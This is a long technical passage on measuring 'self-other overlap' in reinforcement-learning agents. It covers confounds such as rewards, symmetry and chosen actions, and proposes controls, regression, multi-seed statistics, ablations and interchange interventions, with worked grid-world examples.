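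DQN and PPO also learn from different data, since DQN reuses stored experience from earlier in training while PPO learns only from what the current policy has just done. To separate the effect of the data from that of the learning objective, the researchers added Deep SARSA, which predicts returns as DQN does but learns from fresh experience as PPO does. In a smaller maze, its activations grouped symmetric positions, as DQN's did. This is good evidence that the objective matters more than the source of the data. But the researchers also gave Deep SARSA an extra reward based on distance to the goal. Symmetric positions are equally far from the goal, so that reward may have encouraged the grouping.

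The contrast was less clear in two other games. In Cartpole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, each network had similar activations for states in which it chose the same move. Only DQN also had more similar activations for mirror-image states than for random ones. In the video game Pong, DQN again showed a slight effect for mirror images, and PPO grouped states by move only in its later layers, most strongly in the part that chooses the moves.

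### Why the objective matters, and what it predicts

DQN may give so much weight to returns because the values it has to predict vary more with distance from the goal than with the choice of move. With a discount factor of 0.99, the best move from ten steps away has a return of 0.99⁹, or 0.914. Stepping away from the goal first has a return of 0.99¹¹, or 0.895, which is only 0.018 lower. From thirty steps away, the best move has a return of 0.747. That is 0.166 lower than from ten steps, a difference about nine times as large as the one between the two moves.

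The move probabilities from PPO's actor depend only on the differences between the moves' scores, so adding 5 to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged. The actor therefore doesn't need to represent distance, as long as its moves are in the right direction.

Halvagal and colleagues explain the DQN result in a similar way, noting that symmetry and value coincide in this maze. If they are right, the same two-agent world could produce high or low self-other overlap depending on the learning algorithm. With shared rewards and the agents at (2, 3) and (5, 2), the two halves of the swapped pair have equal value but different best moves, so DQN should produce higher overlap than PPO. With independent rewards and the agents at (2, 3) and (2, 5), the values differ but the best move is the same, so PPO should produce higher overlap than DQN.

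Nobody appears to have tested this. The maze had only one agent, and two agents learning at the same time keep changing each other's returns, which could blur the pattern. DQN also sometimes groups states by move, as it did in Cartpole. Still, a researcher who finds high overlap in an agent trained with one algorithm has good reason to repeat the experiment with a different algorithm before drawing conclusions about the agent.

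### A rise that looks like development

Halvagal and colleagues also tracked similarity during training. With both algorithms, similarity first rose for pairs of positions in general, then stayed high only for the pairs that the algorithm tends to group. These were symmetric pairs for DQN and same-move pairs for PPO. Each grouping appeared before the agent's performance peaked.

The maze contains no other agent, so the early rise there can't be a merging of self and other. In a two-agent world, the same pattern could easily be mistaken for a developmental stage. Self-other overlap would rise early, while the agent was still clumsy, and then fall as it learned to tell self and other apart, much as Nagai's robot did.

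One possible cause is that the agent first learns about a few positions near the goal and treats all the others alike. Centred activations sum to zero, so similarity can rise across most pairs only if a few activations are large and point the other way. For example, if nine positions have an activation of 1 on a single unit and a tenth has −9, the average similarity over all 45 pairs is 0.6. Most swapped pairs in a two-agent world would fall into the large group, and their overlap would be high simply because the agent hadn't yet learned much about either situation.

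Tracking unrelated pairs alongside the swapped ones would reveal this. Suppose overlap for swapped pairs goes from 0.3 to 0.7 and back to 0.4 during training, while similarity for unrelated pairs goes from 0.1 to 0.5 and back to 0.2. The gap is 0.2 throughout, so the apparent stage has nothing to do with self and other.

The index of mirror-like units in Wyrick's networks also peaked early and then declined. The index isn't a similarity score, so a general rise in similarity wouldn't by itself produce that peak. The resemblance is a reason to check for this confound, but it doesn't show that the confound caused the result.

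### Experiments that changed the rewards between agents

A few multi-agent studies have varied rewards and examined the networks' internal activity, though none measured overlap on swapped pairs. In *Inter-brain neural dynamics in biological and artificial intelligence systems*, Zhang, Phi and colleagues (2025) trained an "explorer" to visit new tiles and a "chaser" to collide with it. The agents learned with PPO, and each had its own recurrent network of 256 units. The researchers looked for shared dimensions, meaning patterns of activity in one network that rose and fell with patterns in the other more than chance would predict.

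The trained pair of agents had several shared dimensions. When Zhang and colleagues removed the reward for collisions, the agents had almost none, even when they could still see each other. Identical actions didn't explain the shared dimensions. Reward clearly mattered, but not because it gave the agents a common interest, since the explorer did worse as the chaser improved. Reward more likely had its effect through behaviour. Without a reward for collisions, the chaser stopped chasing, so the two networks had fewer events in common to respond to. The study also compared two networks at the same moment, and the activity of two networks can vary together even if neither represents self and other alike.

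In *Hidden Coalitions in Multi-Agent AI*, Berg, Schneider and Bailey (2026) trained twelve agents in three groups of four. Each agent chose one of four actions and received a larger reward the more its group agreed, plus a bonus for matching a particular partner. The researchers measured the mutual information between agents' hidden activations, which is how much knowing one agent's activation reduces uncertainty about another's. It was higher within groups than between them. When two agents swapped groups during training, their mutual information shifted to their new groups in all five runs.

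The members of a group received the same random cue as part of their input, so the overlap need not come from the rewards. These networks have no memory, so once training stops, an agent's activation can change from one episode to the next only if its input changes, and only the cues changed. Agents could therefore share information only with members of their own group, and would do so even if their weights were random. Rewards could affect only how strongly the networks responded to the cues.

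In a control from the same study, Berg and colleagues trained twelve agents separately, each to copy its group's fixed rule, so no agent's reward depended on another agent. When each agent received its own random input, mutual information was nearly the same within groups as between them (a ratio of 1.01). When all the agents received the same input, the group structure appeared.

*Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)* (2025) varied whether an agent could influence which subtask its partner took on, rather than what the agent earned. Partners were faster at some subtasks than at others. A simple classifier could read a partner's abilities from an agent's hidden activations, but much less accurately if the agent had trained without this influence. This fits the account of chosen actions, because a partner's speed affects the agent's best move only if the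 agent can steer the partner, and training tends to preserve differences that affect the best move.

A direct experiment would change only β, keep the world, the inputs and the algorithm fixed, and measure overlap on swapped pairs. No one seems to have published one.

### Is valuing alike the point?

An empathy researcher could object to treating reward as a confound. If caring about another's outcome consists of valuing it like one's own, then an agent with α = β cares, and high overlap between "I am about to eat" and "you are about to eat" is how that caring appears in its network. Controlling for equal value would then remove what the researcher wanted to measure.

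Some evidence supports this reply. In *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (2025), simple agents had to keep an internal state within bounds and could share food. They shared reliably only when the designers coupled the two agents' internal states, so that one agent's need also counted as the other's. As we would expect if the reply is right, perceiving the partner's need was not enough without a stake in the partner's state.

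Such values can also outlast the rewards that created them. In *Value Internalization* (2024), a simulated caregiver rewarded an agent whenever another player reached a goal, which required the agent to move a boulder out of the way. After the caregiver left, an ordinary agent stopped helping, but one that had learned an internal model of the caregiver's rewards kept helping, even in new environments.

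The objection that training erases overlap does not hold when rewards are shared. If the other's cookie in the earlier example also gives the agent a reward of 10, the same learning rule raises the estimate from 2 to 6, then 8, then 9. Predicting equal value for the two cookies is then correct, so training will preserve that prediction as long as the rewards stay the same.

But equal value is not enough for caring. If a machine dropped food worth 1 on a timer, it would give the agent the same expected return as a partner about to eat does when rewards are shared, yet nobody would say that the agent cared about the machine. The reply is strongest where the value depends on how well the other agent is doing, as in the homeostatic study. It is weaker in the coin game, where a coin gives both agents the same reward whoever collects it.

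Of the four claims, the reply supports the shared-code claim, with value as the shared variable, but it doesn't establish the use claim. PPO's critic guides training but isn't used to choose moves afterwards. DQN chooses moves by comparing predicted returns, so anything that raises all of them equally doesn't change the choice. With either algorithm, the agent could value both outcomes alike without that value affecting what it does next.

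The reply also doesn't support the selfhood claim. When rewards are fully shared, the return is the same whichever agent eats, so a network that only estimated returns could fail to distinguish the agents without making its estimates less accurate.

The reply also does not apply to chosen actions. In the first row of the table, the correct move is left in both halves of the pair, even when the rewards are opposed. A network organised by moves would show high overlap there between an agent about to eat and an agent about to lose its food to a rival.

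## Which controls can separate the explanations?

No single control separates a shared self-other code from all four confounds, but several together can nearly do so. None of the seven controls in this section changes a trained network's weights or activations. Most compare agents trained under different conditions, and the rest need only a careful choice of observations. Nobody appears to have run the full set on self-other overlap, so most of the controls are proposals, with predictions based on how such networks behave.

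### Untrained networks and lone agents

The untrained baseline takes almost no extra work. The researcher saves the network before the first training step, records its activations for the same pairs of observations, and compares their overlap with the trained network's. Halvagal and colleagues made this comparison for pairs of positions in their single-agent maze. They plotted similarity before and after training next to the average over all pairs, which would show a general rise in similarity.

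The untrained baseline tests whether the input and the architecture are enough to produce the overlap. It can fail when the untrained score is close to the maximum. With walls in the input, a random first layer scores 0.93 on a swapped pair, so even perfect overlap would add only 0.07. A trained score below the baseline isn't evidence against a shared code, because training may have made the codes for the two agents' positions less similar while adding a unit that responds to both agents.

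An agent trained alone is a second baseline. It has learned about food, walls and moves, but not about other agents. If it shows as much overlap as an agent trained with others, experience with other agents probably didn't create the overlap.

There is a trap in this control, because the plane for the other agent stays empty throughout solitary training. Standard learning rules change the weight from input j to unit i in proportion to

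δᵢxⱼ

where δᵢ is the error signal at the unit and xⱼ is the input. If xⱼ is always zero, the weight keeps its random starting value. When the researcher finally shows this agent another one, the new mark passes through untrained weights, and the comparison is partly with a random layer again. Putting a motionless dummy in a random cell of that plane in each training episode avoids the problem.

Training an agent alone also changes its values, because a lone agent eventually gets the food. In the running example, with the same discounting and failed moves as before, its expected return is about 1 beside the food and 0.94 from the far corner. With a competitor and independent rewards, these returns would be about 1 and 0. If similar values raise overlap, the lone agent could have a higher overlap score than one trained with a competitor.

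### Changing how the other agent looks, or what it is

Researchers can test for shared visual features by giving each agent a new appearance in every episode. For example, eight extra planes could hold a random list of eight numbers in each agent's cell, while the usual planes still mark which agent is which. If the overlap comes from a detector for a common appearance, randomising appearances should reduce the overlap.

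Two random lists of eight zeros and ones have a cosine similarity of about 0.5, so the agents would still look half alike. With random lists of +1 and −1, the similarity averages 0. In Wyrick's game, where a 9 marks distress in both characters, the equivalent control would be to draw each character's distress symbol from a larger set. That set shouldn't consist only of large numbers, or a unit that detects large numbers could replace the detector for 9s. Randomising the agents also leaves the walls and food the same in both halves of the pair.

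In *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis*, Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues (2022) trained one image network on ordinary pictures from ten categories and another on the same pictures with one pixel added to each, whose position indicated the category. The second network relied on the pixel so heavily that it performed near chance without it. They then compared the networks using representational similarity analysis (RSA), which correlates one network's table of similarities with another's.

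One experiment compared two networks on pictures with an added pixel whose position depended on the picture's category. Categories that the first network represented as similar had pixels close together. On these pictures, the two networks' similarity tables matched almost as well as those of two normally trained networks. The match was much weaker when the pixel positions ignored the first network's similarities, and it was also weak on pictures without the pixel. A high score therefore didn't mean that the networks used the same features, and removing the suspected feature, the pixel, exposed the difference.

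Dujmović and colleagues doubt that statistical corrections can solve this problem for natural images, because the researcher doesn't know what all the confounds are. They recommend experiments that manipulate the suspected feature. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues (2024) repeat this advice in *Inferring DNN-Brain Alignment Using Representational Similarity Analyses Can Be Problematic*. A grid world is a much easier case because its designer chose every input number and can change each one separately.

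Replacing the other agent with a moving object tests whether overlap depends on the companion being an agent. The researcher records an agent's path and replays it with an object that looks the same. A trained network without memory can't tell the two apart, because each frame looks identical, so the researcher has to train a separate set of agents whose only companion is the object. For a fair comparison, the object should remove the food on reaching it and affect the agents' rewards as a companion agent would.

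If overlap stays the same when a replayed object replaces the companion, the network probably has a code for "something is about to take the food" that doesn't depend on agents. If overlap falls, the result is less clear, because a replayed object never reacts. An agent can learn to block or lure a companion that reacts, and those different moves could change the overlap by themselves. Forli and Yartsev ran a simpler test of this kind, comparing bats' responses to another bat and to an object.

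### One network or two

To test the effect of parameter sharing, the researcher trains some pairs of agents that share a network and others that have separate networks. Both halves of a swapped pair should go through the same agent's network. Cosine similarity between A's activation in one network and B's in another would be meaningless, because unit 12 in one has no particular relation to unit 12 in the other.

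If sharing a network produced the overlap, giving each agent its own network should reduce it. This control is weaker in a symmetric world. When the two networks learn the same habits, each agent is sometimes beside the food and sometimes far from it, so each network still trains on both halves of the swapped pairs about equally often. To remove the symmetry, the agents also need different habits, which they could learn if, for example, one always started on the left side of the grid.

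Using separate networks can also change how well the agents perform. Hu and colleagues found that separate networks work better when the agents' patterns of action differ a lot, and a shared network works better when the agents act alike. A difference in overlap between the two set-ups could therefore reflect a difference in skill. A shared network also receives two agents' observations in every episode, while each separate network receives only one agent's. Researchers should compare networks that have trained on equal numbers of observations and earn similar returns.

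### Matching the pairs

Distance, best action and value vary from pair to pair within one network, so the researcher can control for them by choosing pairs. Each swapped pair that shows an event needs a comparison pair that lacks the event but has the same input similarity, distance between the agents, relation between the best moves and difference in value. A shared code for the event would then produce more overlap in the pairs that show it, whereas the four confounds alone would produce equal overlap in both groups.

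Matching for distance must include how far each mark moves. When two agents two cells apart trade places, each mark moves two cells, so each mark in the comparison pair should also move two cells. The comparison should also match how the input encodes absence. In the physical-deception experiment by Carauleanu and colleagues, adding an eleventh input that is 1 only when the red agent is in range would make the two zeros unambiguous. Both agents start each episode within range of each other, so real observations without the red agent occur only later in an episode.

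Matching often fails because too few pairs are available. In the running example, one agent is beside the food and the other is not in 1,652 swapped pairs. Only 120 have the same single best move in both halves, because this requires both agents to be in line with the food and on the same side of it. The agents are at least three cells apart in only 20 of those. If rewards are independent and the values must also match, no pairs remain, because the value is always higher for the agent beside the food.

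### Shared against opposed rewards

For the last control, the researcher trains one set of agents with shared rewards and another with opposed rewards, leaving everything else the same. If equal values produce the overlap, it should be lower with opposed rewards. The overlap should not change if chosen actions produce it, because the best moves in the running example don't depend on the rewards.

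In many other tasks, agents with opposed rewards would block or avoid each other, so their moves and experiences would change along with their values. The collision task that Zhang and colleagues studied had this problem. Testing both sets of agents on the same fixed list of observations, and keeping only the observations for which they choose the same moves, removes part of the problem, but it can't undo the difference in what they experienced during training.

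### What each explanation predicts

Each table entry gives the expected overlap in the first condition named in its row, relative to the second. The entries assume that the researcher has avoided the failures described above and that only one explanation applies.

| Comparison | Shared visual features | Symmetry and position coding | Rewards | Chosen actions | Shared self-other code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
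| Untrained network against trained | Equal | Equal if the input alone causes it, otherwise lower | Lower | Lower | Lower |
| Trained alone against trained in company | Equal | Equal for nearness, lower for symmetry | Equal if rewards were shared, otherwise higher | Equal | Lower |
| Random appearances against fixed ones | Lower | Equal | Equal | Equal | Equal |
| Companion is an object against an agent | Equal | Equal | Equal | Equal | Lower if the code is specific to agents |
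| Separate networks against a shared one | Equal | Lower for symmetry if habits differ | Equal | Equal | Equal or lower |
| Pairs with the event against matched pairs without it | Equal | Equal | Equal | Equal | Higher |
| Opposed rewards against shared ones | Equal | Equal | Lower | Equal if the best moves stay the same | Equal, unless the code stands for value |

The matched pairs are the closest to a decisive test, but they are also the first to run out. The controls in the other rows are more useful in combination. For example, if overlap persists when appearances are randomized but falls when an object replaces the companion, it is hard to explain by a shared appearance. Several explanations are likely to hold at once in a real agent, so the size of each change matters as well as its direction.

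### Removing input similarity by regression

Regression is an alternative to matching that keeps all the pairs and estimates how much each confound contributes. Cui and colleagues use it on whole tables of similarities. Let Kᵢⱼ be the similarity between a layer's activations for inputs i and j, and K⁰ᵢⱼ the similarity between the inputs themselves. They assume

Kᵢⱼ = αK⁰ᵢⱼ + εᵢⱼ

and choose the α that makes the leftover parts ε as small as possible in total squared size:

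α = Σᵢⱼ K⁰ᵢⱼKᵢⱼ / Σᵢⱼ (K⁰ᵢⱼ)²

The corrected similarity is then

dKᵢⱼ = Kᵢⱼ − αK⁰ᵢⱼ

A curve fit little better than a straight line, especially in early layers. For uncentred activations in a small agent, the equation should at least include a constant, because a random ReLU layer gives some overlap even to two inputs with nothing in common, and a line through the origin can't reproduce that.

The correction weakens in deep layers, so Cui and colleagues also tried regressing out the previous layer's similarities instead of the input's. They compared trained networks with networks randomised in two ways. The share of trained pairs that CKA detected rose from 4% to 78% in the fifth block of layers with one way of randomising, but fell from 100% to 42% in the fourth block with the other. They warn that the method discards information from all the earlier layers.

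Regression on whole tables doesn't help with CKA between self and other observations, so a researcher studying overlap should run the regression on individual pairs instead. For pair p, it could take the form

overlapₚ = b₀ + b₁inputₚ + b₂moveₚ + b₃tradeₚ + b₄eventₚ + eₚ

"Input" is the similarity of the two observations. The next three variables are each 1 or 0. "Move" is 1 if the agent chooses the same move in both observations, "trade" is 1 if the two agents have traded places, and "event" is 1 if they have traded places and one of them is beside the food in each observation. The last term, eₚ, is whatever the equation leaves unexplained. The coefficient b₄ is the estimated amount of overlap associated with the event after accounting for the other terms.

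### A worked example

Suppose that a researcher trains an agent with shared rewards in the running example, without the wall plane. In every pair of observations, each agent's mark moves two cells, so nearness is the same throughout. Some agent always gets the food fairly soon, so all the values lie between about 0.9 and 1, and the regression can do without a term for value. The trained figures are invented, and the untrained ones are those of a very wide random layer:

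| Type of pair | Input similarity | Untrained overlap | Trained overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food in different cells, different moves | 0 | 0.32 | 0.30 |
| Food in the same cell, different moves | 1/3 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| Food in the same cell, same move | 1/3 | 0.50 | 0.57 |
| Same, and the agents trade places away from the food | 1/3 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Same, but one agent is beside the food each time | 1/3 | 0.50 | 0.72 |

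The raw overlap for the event is 0.72. Subtracting the untrained baseline leaves 0.22, which a researcher might report as learned self-other overlap.

The regression gives a much smaller figure, 0.05 for the event itself. These averages fit the equation exactly, so comparing each row with the next gives the coefficients. Having the food in the same cell adds 0.15 and raises input similarity by 1/3, so b₁ is 0.45. Choosing the same move adds 0.12. Trading places adds 0.10 even when neither agent is beside the food, perhaps because some units respond to an occupied cell regardless of who is in it.

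The remaining 0.05 could reflect a shared self-other code, such as a unit that responds when either agent is beside the food, but the regression can't show whether the agent's behaviour depends on that unit.

Whether 0.05 is large depends on the scale. Khaous and Wisniewski (2026), in *A Better Metric Will Not Save You*, suggest measuring such effects against the distance between an untrained network's score and a perfect one. They compared speech models with the known acoustic layout of vowels in fifteen languages. Untrained networks scored 0.50, so an effect of 0.05 would cover about a tenth of the distance to 1. By coincidence, 0.05 also covers about a tenth of the distance here.

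Their main finding suggests that the choice of events can affect the result. Pre-trained speech models scored about 0.05 higher than simple spectral measurements, but comparing a different set of the same number of vowel categories changed that gap by 0.146 on average. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023), a survey, had already listed the choice of inputs among the things that affect similarity scores. A researcher who finds an effect for "beside the food" should therefore repeat the analysis with other events, such as being stuck or reaching an exit.

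A small remainder can still affect the agent's behavior. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) describes small networks trained to output two features that differed in difficulty. The similarity between two networks didn't reliably reflect whether they computed the same features. An agent could likewise rely heavily on a variable that accounts for little of its activation.

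### Counting training runs instead of pairs

A single network can provide thousands of pairs of observations, but the pairs aren't independent. A hundred observations form 4,950 pairs, and each observation appears in 99 of them. Cui and colleagues tested for the resulting correlation in their regression and found no serious sign of it. But all the pairs also depend on the same random starting weights and training history. A claim about what a kind of agent tends to learn needs several training runs with different random seeds, and each run should count as one data point.

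Suppose eight runs give these invented values for the event coefficient: 0.09, 0.02, 0.07, −0.01, 0.05, 0.10, 0.03 and 0.05. The mean is 0.05, with a standard error of 0.013. Now suppose the researcher had trained only the sixth agent and treated 2,000 of its pairs as independent, half with the event and half without. If overlap had a standard deviation of 0.1 within each half, the standard error would have been about 0.0045. The coefficient of 0.10 would then have appeared to be 22 standard errors above zero, even though the fourth run of the same experiment gave a negative coefficient.

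A sign-flip test needs few assumptions. If the event had no effect and the runs scattered evenly around zero, each value would be as likely to be negative as positive. Eight values allow 2⁸ = 256 combinations of signs. Only the actual combination and the one in which −0.01 becomes positive give a mean at least as high as the observed one, so the one-sided p-value is 2/256, or 0.008. At least five runs are needed to get below the usual threshold of 0.05, because the lowest possible p-value is 1/16 with four runs and 1/32 with five.

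Training with several seeds also helps control for symmetry, which can give equally capable networks different similarity scores. Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth add that the choice of test inputs can hide or exaggerate these differences. Wyrick's many checkpoints can't replace multiple seeds, because checkpoints from the same training run aren't independent.

A permutation test answers a narrower question about one network. The researcher shuffles which other observation goes with which self observation, recalculates the overlap score, and repeats this K times. In the form given by Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, the p-value is

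p = (1 + number of shuffled scores at least as high as the real one) / (K + 1)

If 4 of 999 shuffled scores reach the real one, p is 5/1,000, or 0.005.

An unrestricted shuffle tests only whether the matched observations have anything in common. In the running example, they share the food's cell, so an untrained network would pass. To test for more than that, the researcher should shuffle only among observations with the same food cell, the same chosen move and the same distance between the agents.

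Gröger and colleagues developed the test for problems that the correction by Cui and colleagues doesn't address. Wide layers can score well by chance when there are few inputs, and reporting only the best layer inflates the score. If a network had ten independent layers, the chance that at least one passed a 5% test by luck would be 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Real layers are correlated, so the inflation is smaller than this. The remedy is to pick the best layer again in every shuffle and compare the original best score with the best scores from the shuffles. The same applies to picking the best checkpoint.

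Comparing whole tables of similarities can also mislead, because their diagonals can make otherwise unrelated tables look correlated. According to *Avoiding illusory effects in representational similarity analysis* (2017), the diagonal should reflect how reliably each condition reproduces its own pattern, but researchers typically don't estimate this. In a network without noise, every diagonal entry is 1. If two 10-by-10 tables have unrelated off-diagonal entries with a mean of 0.3 and a standard deviation of 0.1, including the diagonals produces a correlation of 0.83.

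To generalise to new events as well as new runs, the researcher has to allow for both kinds of variation. Schütt, Kipnis and colleagues (2021), in *Statistical inference on representational geometries*, do this for brain data, where people take the place of training runs. They use the bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by drawing repeatedly from the data with replacement. Drawing people and conditions together counts the measurement noise three times, so they correct the variance, which for runs and events becomes

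V = 2(V_runs + V_events) − V_both

Suppose the true variances are 4 for runs, 9 for events and 2 for noise. Drawing only runs gives 4 + 2 = 6, drawing only events gives 9 + 2 = 11, and drawing both gives 4 + 9 + 6 = 19. The corrected value is 2 × (6 + 11) − 19 = 15, which counts the noise once.

### When a control removes the effect itself

Some controls can remove a real effect, a problem called over-control. In the worked example, the regression treated the chosen move as a confound. But suppose the agent has a shared code for "someone is about to eat", and this code makes it stand still in both halves of the pair. The code then causes the matching moves, so removing their contribution removes part of what the researcher wanted to measure.

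Suppose the agent chooses the same move in 80% of pairs with the event and in 30% of otherwise similar pairs without it. If the event adds 0.05 directly and choosing the same move adds 0.12, the event also adds 0.12 × (0.80 − 0.30) = 0.06 through the moves, for a total of 0.11. A regression with the move term gives 0.05 for the event, while one without it gives 0.11.

The better estimate is 0.11 if the code caused the moves to match, and 0.05 if the agents merely stood where the same move was best. The overlap scores are identical in both cases, so a researcher should report both figures and the assumption behind each. To decide between them, the researcher has to change the activation and observe whether the move changes.

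The empathy researcher raises the same problem, about value instead of the move, when objecting to treating reward as a confound. Regressing out the previous layer can also remove too much, because a code that first appears in layer one would vanish from the corrected scores for layer two.

When the researcher chooses the observations, the network can't affect the walls, the food cells or the distance between the agents, so controlling for these is safe as long as enough observation pairs remain. Moves, value estimates and earlier activations all come from the network, and a shared code could work through any of them. Controlling for them could therefore remove some of the overlap that the code produces.

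## Can ablations and interventions show that the agent uses a shared code?

Ablations and interventions can show that an agent's behaviour depends on a variable common to self and other. Similarity scores cannot show this. Ablations and interventions are worse at showing what the variable stands for. Nobody appears to have run these tests on matched self and other observations in a small agent, although one grid-world study of a related question came close to doing so.

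A commenter on Carauleanu's 2023 talk, *Towards empathy in RL agents and beyond*, asked whether Carauleanu could intervene to raise or lower some measure of empathy "without changing orthogonal metrics very much", meaning measures of unrelated abilities. The condition is sensible because damage that makes an agent worse at everything will also make it worse at responding to others.

The same commenter was wary of drawing conclusions from 3-by-3 grids, and interventions don't remove that worry. With one piece of food and two agents in different cells, a 3-by-3 grid has only 9 × 8 × 7 = 504 arrangements. An agent can see them all in training and learn a separate response to each. A 5-by-5 grid has 13,800, so a researcher can hold some back from training and test whether a variable still works in arrangements the agent has never seen.

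### A world in which the other agent matters

In the running example, the best move is towards the food wherever the other agent stands, so the agent has no other-directed behaviour for these tests to measure.

*Perspective Taking in Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Labash, Aru and colleagues, 2019) describes a grid world without this gap. The agent gains 1,000 reward for eating food that a dominant agent can't see and loses 1,000 for eating food that the dominant agent can see, so the right choice depends on where the dominant agent stands and which way it faces. The trained agents learned to pass simple tests of this kind. But the two agents have different roles, so swapping them changes the task.

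The running example stays symmetric if we add a second piece of food, worth half as much as the main food, in row 5, column 5, and an extra action, "eat", which takes food from a neighbouring cell. Each agent earns only what it eats, and the episode lasts until both pieces are gone. An agent beside the main food should eat it. If the other agent is beside the main food instead, the agent should switch to the smaller piece. If neither is beside the main food, the closer agent should approach it.

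Two invented networks behave in this way. In the "shared" network, unit F is 1 when either agent is beside the main food, and unit S is 1 when the agent itself is. The network scores its three options and takes the highest:

eat = 2F + 2S − 3

switch = 2F − 2S − 1

approach = 0

When the agent is beside the food, the scores for eating, switching and approaching are 1, −1 and 0, so it eats. When the other agent is beside the food, the scores are −1, 1 and 0, so the first agent switches. When neither is beside the food, the scores are −3, −1 and 0, so the first agent approaches.

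The "separate" network has unit S and a unit O, which is 1 when the other agent is beside the food:

eat = 2S − 1

switch = 2O − 1

approach = 0

It also contains F, a feature detector that no later layer uses. The two networks make the same choice in all three situations, so nobody could tell them apart by watching them play.

### Cross-decoding

Cross-decoding means training a classifier on self observations and testing it on other observations. The researcher first records activations from observations in which the agent is beside the food and from others in which it isn't, keeping the other agent away from the food throughout. A linear classifier learns weights w and a threshold b, and predicts "beside the food" when

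w · h > b

where h is the activation. The researcher then tests it, without further training, on observations in which the agent is away from the food and the other agent is beside it half of the time. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

Cross-decoding is a stricter test than cosine similarity, which was 0.93 for the swapped pair even in an untrained layer. When the two agents have separate input planes, random weights don't link a mark in the other agent's plane to the same cell in the self plane, so an untrained network should cross-decode at about chance. If the input shows both agents in a single plane, the classifier gets the same kind of input in training and testing, so its success isn't evidence of a shared code.

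Expected returns can confound the classifier too. The agent's expected return is high when it is beside the food, so the classifier may learn to detect high expected return instead of position. It would then appear to cross-decode well when rewards are shared, but do worse than chance when they are independent, because the agent's own expected return falls when the other agent is beside the food.

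In the shared network, the result also depends on which observations the classifier is trained on. F and S always agree in self observations, so a classifier trained on those could rely on S alone, and it would then fail completely on other observations. If it weights F and S equally, its sum is 2 for "beside" and 0 for "away", with a threshold of 1. For an other observation with the other agent beside the food, the sum is 1, exactly on the threshold. A classifier trained on other observations can use only F, and it works perfectly on self observations. A researcher should therefore train on each kind of observation and test on the other, and check whether the sums rank the observations correctly as well as how many labels are right.

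Both invented networks can pass a cross-decoding test because both contain F. Such a test can show that a common signal is present, but not whether the agent uses it.

### Removing the common direction

Ablation means removing part of a network's activity and observing what changes. Removing F from the shared network lowers the scores for eating and switching. An agent beside the food now scores eating at −1, switching at −3 and walking on at 0, so it tries to walk on instead of eating. When the other agent is beside the food, the scores are −3, −1 and 0, so it heads for food it can't get. When neither agent is beside the food, its choice doesn't change, so the effect is selective, as the 2023 commenter asked. Removing F from the separate network changes nothing. Wyrick's mirror-like units in the Frog and Toad game would be good candidates for the same test.

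A trained layer probably spreads such a variable over many units, so the researcher has to remove a direction instead of a unit. If c is a vector of length 1 that points along the variable, and μ is the layer's average activation, the ablated activation is

h′ = h − ((h − μ) · c) c

This sets the component along c to its average and leaves everything at right angles to c unchanged.

Using the average of the self and other directions as the common direction c can make an agent appear to have a shared code when it has none. Suppose that a is the direction in which activations move when the agent itself is beside the food, and b the direction when the other agent is, both of length 1, with similarity ρ = a · b. Removing their average direction removes a share (1 + ρ)/2 of each signal. This is half of each signal even when ρ = 0 and the two have nothing in common, so both behaviours could suffer.

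A safer procedure is to find *a* from self observations alone, remove it, and measure the effect on other-directed behaviour. Removing *a* leaves a fraction 1 − ρ² of the other signal, which is all of it if ρ = 0 and 36% if ρ = 0.8.

The researcher also needs a comparison ablation. A random direction is too easy a comparison, because in a layer of 64 units it contains on average only 1/64 of any given signal. A better comparison would be a direction that encodes something else the agent needs, such as the way to the smaller food, provided that activations vary about as much along it as along the direction being tested.

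Finally, the ablation should run through whole episodes. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026), a study of language models playing strategic games, points out that a changed action alters the history on which later decisions depend. In the food world, an agent that wrongly heads for the main food may turn back once that food is gone and still reach the smaller piece. A test of single moves would record a serious error, even though the agent might lose little food.

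### Moving "beside the food" from self to other

An interchange intervention copies part of the activation from one input into the processing of another. It lets the researcher make a more specific prediction than ablation does, because it adds a particular piece of information instead of removing one.

The source is a self observation. The agent is in row 2, column 3, beside the main food in row 2, column 2, and the other agent is in row 5, column 2. The correct action is to eat. In the base observation, the agent is in row 5, column 2, and the other agent is in row 1, column 5. Neither is beside the food, but the agent would get to the main food first, so it should move up.

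The researcher runs the network on both observations, replaces the base's component along c with the source's, and lets the network finish:

h′ = h_base + ((h_source − h_base) · c) c

If c carries a shared variable that the agent uses, the layer now represents someone as beside the food, while the rest of the activation still represents the agent as three rows away. In the shared network, F becomes 1 and S stays 0. The agent should therefore move right, towards the smaller food, as it would if the other agent were beside the main food. It would then be giving way to the other agent because of information that came entirely from its own case.

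If the patch changes only an idle detector, the agent will still move up. If the patch carries over the agent's own situation, or just the action chosen in the source, the agent will try to eat where there is no food. These cells were chosen so that each of the three explanations predicts a different action.

To check the result, the researcher can actually put the other agent beside the food and compare the agent's choices with those it made after the patch. *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (2026) runs a similar check on a model that infers an agent's goal from its movements. It edits one of the model's estimates of the agent's mental state, then compares the predicted goal with the one a simulated agent pursues when placed in that state. Without the simulated agent, the edit would show only how the model's output changes.

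### When the detector does real work

An idle detector is easy to rule out. A detector that drives behaviour is much harder. The F in the shared network might stand for "someone is about to eat", or it might respond to any mark in a cell next to the food. The two nearly always occur together, so most of the tests give the same result:

| Test | Shared code for "about to eat" | Working detector for a mark beside the food | Idle detector |
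|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-decoding | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Ablation, agent beside the food | Stops eating | Stops eating | Still eats |
| Ablation, other agent beside the food | Stops switching | Stops switching | Still switches |
| Interchange | Switches | Switches | Still approaches |
| A frozen agent beside the food | Variable off | Variable on | Variable on |

The last row needs another change to the world. Suppose agents sometimes freeze for ten turns, and an extra input indicates when this has happened. A frozen agent beside the food isn't about to eat, so the picture no longer matches the state. If the variable stays on, it was tracking the picture. The agents have to experience freezing during training, since otherwise the new input would pass through untrained weights.

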